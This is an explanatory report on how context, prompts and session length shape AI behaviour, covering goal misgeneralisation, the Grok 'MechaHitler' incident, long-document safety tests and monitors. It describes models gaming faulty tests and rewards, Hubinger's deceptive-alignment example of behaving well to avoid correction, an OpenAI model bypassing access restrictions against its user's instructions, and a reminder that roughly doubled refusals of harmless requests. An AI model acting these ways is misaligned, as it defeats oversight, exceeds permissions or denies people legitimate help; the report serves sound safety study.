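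Running an agent for longer than its training episodes can also expose a wrong goal. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed any monster that touched the agent. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

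A prompt can produce a similar mistake without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating sums such as $j + o - 6$. Each sum had exactly two unknown values, and the model was supposed to ask for them before answering. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew every value. It had apparently learned from the examples to ask at least one question first.

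Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require an agent to represent a goal or want anything, so these results do not show that the agents do. They also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how common it is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict which goal it will pursue, using agents from over 100 training set-ups, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

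### Learning to exploit the score within a session

An agent may also learn to satisfy whatever measures its success instead of doing the task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that when developers train an agent to be honest by evaluating its answers, it may learn to imitate the evaluation instead, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Honesty and imitation would earn the same reward until the evaluator made a mistake.

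A language model can find such a gap while its weights stay fixed. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* distinguishes this from reward hacking during training, where rewards change the weights.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind. A model attempts a task, sees its reward, reflects and tries again in the same context, as in LaMer, but its weights are not trained. The tasks offer increasingly serious ways to gain reward dishonestly, and in the last one the model can tamper with the reward itself. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found a new way to game the task after a single reflection. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that this can happen after one round of feedback, but not how often it does.

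The problem persists in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote code, received the results of some faulty test cases and revised their work. The models could not alter the tests. Suppose a program is meant to return the larger of two numbers, but one test wrongly lists 3 as the answer for the pair 3 and 8. A model could pass that test by adding a special case to a correct program. Even the latest models showed a considerable amount of such behaviour. Training that included faulty feedback reduced it, but a significant amount remained.

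These studies show that feedback within a session can change a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the model has an aim of its own. A model given a score and a request to improve may interpret the request as an instruction to raise the score. The special case in the example could be an attempt to cheat, or the model may have taken the tests as a literal description of what the user wanted.

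### An aim that depends on recent experience

The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right was in its weights, so any level with a moved coin could reveal it. An agent with a memory can pursue different aims after different experiences, even if its weights stay the same. Gopher's habit of asking questions came from ten dialogues, and ten different dialogues would probably have given it a different habit.

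Inspecting the weights may therefore not reveal which aim a system will pursue. In principle it could reveal how the system would act after any history, but the number of possible histories is vast. On a two-armed bandit, each pull can go four ways, because the agent picks one of two arms and either gets a reward or doesn't, so twenty pulls can go $4^{20}$ ways, or over a trillion. But if one arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, each result moves the log odds that a given arm is the better one up or down by the same amount, so these histories lead to only 21 beliefs. An inspector who could read the current belief from the agent's activations would not need to know its full history. Function vectors offer a partial summary of this kind for simple prompts, but a long conversation could affect a model in many more ways.

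Hubinger and colleagues considered a more serious possibility, that a network could work out from its inputs what training rewards without adopting that as its own objective. They call such a network deceptively aligned if it behaves well only to avoid being changed. The network would need an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the selection will end.

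In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, but its developers reward it for reaching corner A and can correct its objective only after the first two episodes. If it goes to B immediately, they correct its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that memory that lasts between episodes would make this second strategy more likely, because an agent could work out what training rewards before the weight updates corrected its objective. None of the experiments above tests this scenario, in which the agent must understand training far better than it would need to for playing a bandit or following a partner.

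The main reply to these worries is that the outer loop also trains how a system adapts. The two-weight model learned to give labels less weight when many of its training labels were wrong. The researchers who built the partner-following agent similarly suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to stop following. The coin and monster experiments suggest that such training can work, though the *COBALT* results suggest that it can leave part of the problem in place.

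This remedy depends on developers including the right situations. Shah and colleagues think it is very hard to anticipate them all, because many features of the world stay constant throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues add that the more complicated an objective is, the more rivals there are that are simpler than it, and training has to rule these out. If a description of the intended objective takes 10 bits, there are about a thousand shorter descriptions, and if it takes 30 bits, there are about a billion. A single change to the environment can rule out many rivals at once, so developers would not need a separate test for each. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels counted against every goal that depended on the coin's usual place.

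## What does this sensitivity mean for testing and deploying models?

A model's answers can depend heavily on its instructions, any examples in the prompt and how long the session has run. A test result therefore describes the model in one setting, and changing that setting may produce a very different result.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A tester who gave the largest GPT-3 no examples would have concluded that it could barely remove stray symbols from words, but it usually could when given examples. To avoid such mistakes, evaluators look for the conditions in which a model does best before they judge what it can't do, a practice they call elicitation. Developers and government institutes that test for dangerous abilities may try several ways of prompting, give the model tools and repeated attempts, or use a version without refusal training. Anyone who gets access to the model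 later can try many of the same things.

Prompting alone can miss an ability. The TAR model's hidden biosecurity knowledge reappeared after fine-tuning, but a tester who had tried only better prompts might well have concluded it was gone. A short fine-tuning run is a stronger test, though it requires access to the weights. The run has to be short because, with enough training data on the subject, the tester would be teaching the model instead of finding out what it knew.

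Examples can also raise a score without revealing any ability. On GPT-3's word-sense task, for instance, they mostly taught the model how to format its answer. Testers can check for this by giving the model examples with the right format but random labels. If the score rises just as much, the correct labels did not teach the model the task.

### The same request with a long document

Capability tests measure the best a model can do, but safety tests need to show the worst it is likely to do in use. Many safety tests use short requests with no text before them. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,543 such requests with the same requests attached to documents on related subjects, which averaged 5,424 words.

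The two scores are not directly comparable. Each request with a document appeared twice, once before the document and once after it, and counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. The middle column below shows how the stricter rule would change the score if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent.

| Model | Safe without a document | Expected from the stricter rule alone | Safe with a document |
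|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The stricter rule could explain most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku but much less than half of it for the two small open models. In practice, two answers to the same request tend to agree, so the middle column probably understates the effect of the documents.

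The documents also changed which models looked safest. Qwen2.5-7B had the best score of the eight open models without the documents but fell to fourth with them, behind three larger models. A panel of AI judges, which was 92% accurate on a test set, decided which answers were safe. All 16 models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But a developer who tests only short requests could still choose the wrong model for work with long documents.

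### Grok in July 2025

Small changes to a prompt have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler and posted offensive stereotypes about Jews, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that it also gave users instructions for breaking into a named man's home and assaulting him.

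Grok's instructions had changed twice in the preceding days. On July 6, xAI published a system prompt with a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to another part of the software added a block of old instructions to the model's input. xAI noticed the bad posts the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

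xAI blamed the second change, in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its staff had tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

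This explanation is plausible because, in the experiments on bad advice, harmful text affected Gemini much more when the prompt invited the model to continue it, and an instruction to match the tone of a thread is a similar invitation.

However, it may not explain every post. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the company's explanation "easily falsified". He said that in one of the most widely shared threads, Grok made the first bigoted remark and carried on while several users objected. His example is strong evidence against Musk's claim that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but weaker evidence against xAI's full statement, because the line about not being afraid to offend could have an effect even when there was no hateful post for Grok to copy.

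Others suggested different causes. NPR linked the episode to the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted on the evening of July 8 but did not include among the three it later blamed. That line had been in place for two days before the worst of the posts, so it probably did not cause them by itself, though it may have made the old instructions more harmful. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) cites Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who pointed to Grok's training on posts from X. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected an early release of the next model, Grok 4, and told AP (2025) that a fix would probably require retraining and that editing the instructions would help only a little. xAI said that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

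The training data and the prompt could both have contributed. Grok must have been able to write such posts before July 7, and the new instructions could have made it much more likely to do so. xAI gave no figures from its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each line of the prompt mattered.

### Long conversations and saved memory

A user can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally, just by talking to it for a long time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

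One explanation, based on the formula for many-shot prompts, is that a long conversation has room for many messages that each make a harmful answer slightly more likely. Another is that the model loses track of its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for hours or days. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training for this ability kept the model's behaviour acceptable for longer. Repeating the instructions late in a session should help if forgetting is the main cause, but if the effects of earlier messages are adding up, the reminder also has to outweigh them.

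OpenAI later said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. But a company's own test covers only the kinds of long conversation the company thought to include.

Saved memory makes this harder to test. Normally, a user can undo in-context learning by starting a new chat, but if the software saves notes from one chat and adds them to the next, part of the old context carries over. A tester who always starts with an empty memory is therefore not testing the system a long-standing user has.

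The same feature can make a system safer, because some dangers appear only across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A model trained for the purpose writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

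OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would be very different products. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that would carry over into later conversations. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

### What developers can do

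The most direct response is to test models in more of the settings where they will be used. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and found that a model that did better on those tests also behaved better in use. However, this approach can require many tests. If a model shows no failures in 300 sessions, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Running 300 sessions for each combination of five session lengths and four kinds of context takes 6,000 sessions, many of them long, and the developer would have to repeat them after each important change.

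Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt overrides the user and the user overrides any text the model finds while it works. This matters in cases like that of OpenAI's long-running model, whose user had told it to report its results only on an internal channel. The public project it was working on had instructions for contributors to submit theirs openly, and the model followed those instead, getting around restrictions on outside access to do so. Ranking would not have helped with Grok, because the harmful instructions came from xAI's own software, and a model that obeyed its developer more faithfully might have behaved even worse.

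A related measure is to label retrieved text as evidence, so that the model uses the facts in it without imitating the behaviour. Such a label in the system prompt protected Gemini in Liu and colleagues' tests. Grok 4 lacked this protection. According to xAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), people asked Grok 4 for its surname, and because it had none, it searched the web, found the viral posts about its predecessor and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Labels like these are easy to add, but they can interfere when a user wants the model to copy a document's style.

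A company also has to control its own edits. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, began publishing its prompts and promised that staff would not be able to alter them without review. These measures did not prevent the July episode. The software developer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published versions. Reviewers therefore need to check the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds. xAI said it normally tests the whole system before releasing changes, but those tests evidently did not stop this change. After the episode, it simulated the threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour. Tests of a new prompt need to include this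 kind of context.

Publishing prompts gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, provided the published text is the one in use. Anthropic archives the system prompts for its Claude chat service, and Willison has used the archive to compare successive versions. xAI updated its public record by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

Some failures will get past every check before release, so developers also monitor sessions as they run. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's newer monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The monitor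 also interrupts some sessions unnecessarily, which OpenAI has been trying to reduce since the first, deliberately cautious version. Developers also need to be able to pause a public chatbot quickly. Grok stayed online for hours after xAI noticed its posts.

### Correcting a model with a sentence or an example

The sensitivity that let a few lines worsen Grok's behaviour also lets developers repair a model without retraining it. For example, adding a single refusal stopped most many-shot attacks on a small Llama model. This kind of fix takes effect at once, and developers can remove it just as quickly if it causes problems.

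Corrections can also go too far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added a simple reminder to the system prompts of three Qwen3 models, telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations. The table gives averages over five safety tests and five tests of excessive refusal.

| Model size | Safe answers, no reminder | Safe answers, with reminder | Harmless requests refused, no reminder | Harmless requests refused, with reminder |
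|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| 8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| 14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

The reminder made all three models safer, but they also refused at least twice as many harmless requests. Most of the extra refusals came from one test of harmless requests that look dangerous. On that test, the 14-billion-parameter model's refusals rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, or about 1.6 in log odds. On a set of disguised harmful requests, its safe answers rose from 40.7% to 71.0%, or about 1.3 in log odds. For difficult requests like these, the reminder seems to have made the model more cautious in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusals of more ordinary harmless requests rose by only a few percentage points.

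The reminder also had a stronger effect on larger models. On the disguised harmful requests, it raised the log odds of a safe answer by about 0.8 in the smallest model, 1.1 in the middle one and 1.3 in the largest. Three models and one reminder are not much evidence, but they suggest that greater sensitivity in larger models could make them easier to correct as well as to misdirect.

Wang and colleagues then trained the models to decide when to look up a list of safety rules. The 4-billion-parameter model's safe answers rose to 98.9%, and its average rate of refusing harmless requests returned to 6.0%, the same as before the reminder. But refusals fell on only one of the five tests, from 19.8% to 6.0%, and rose on the other four. That one test consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, and it comes from the same source as some of the training data. The model that judged the answers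 was from the same family as the one that set the rewards in training, so the trained model may have learned some of the judge's preferences along with the rules.
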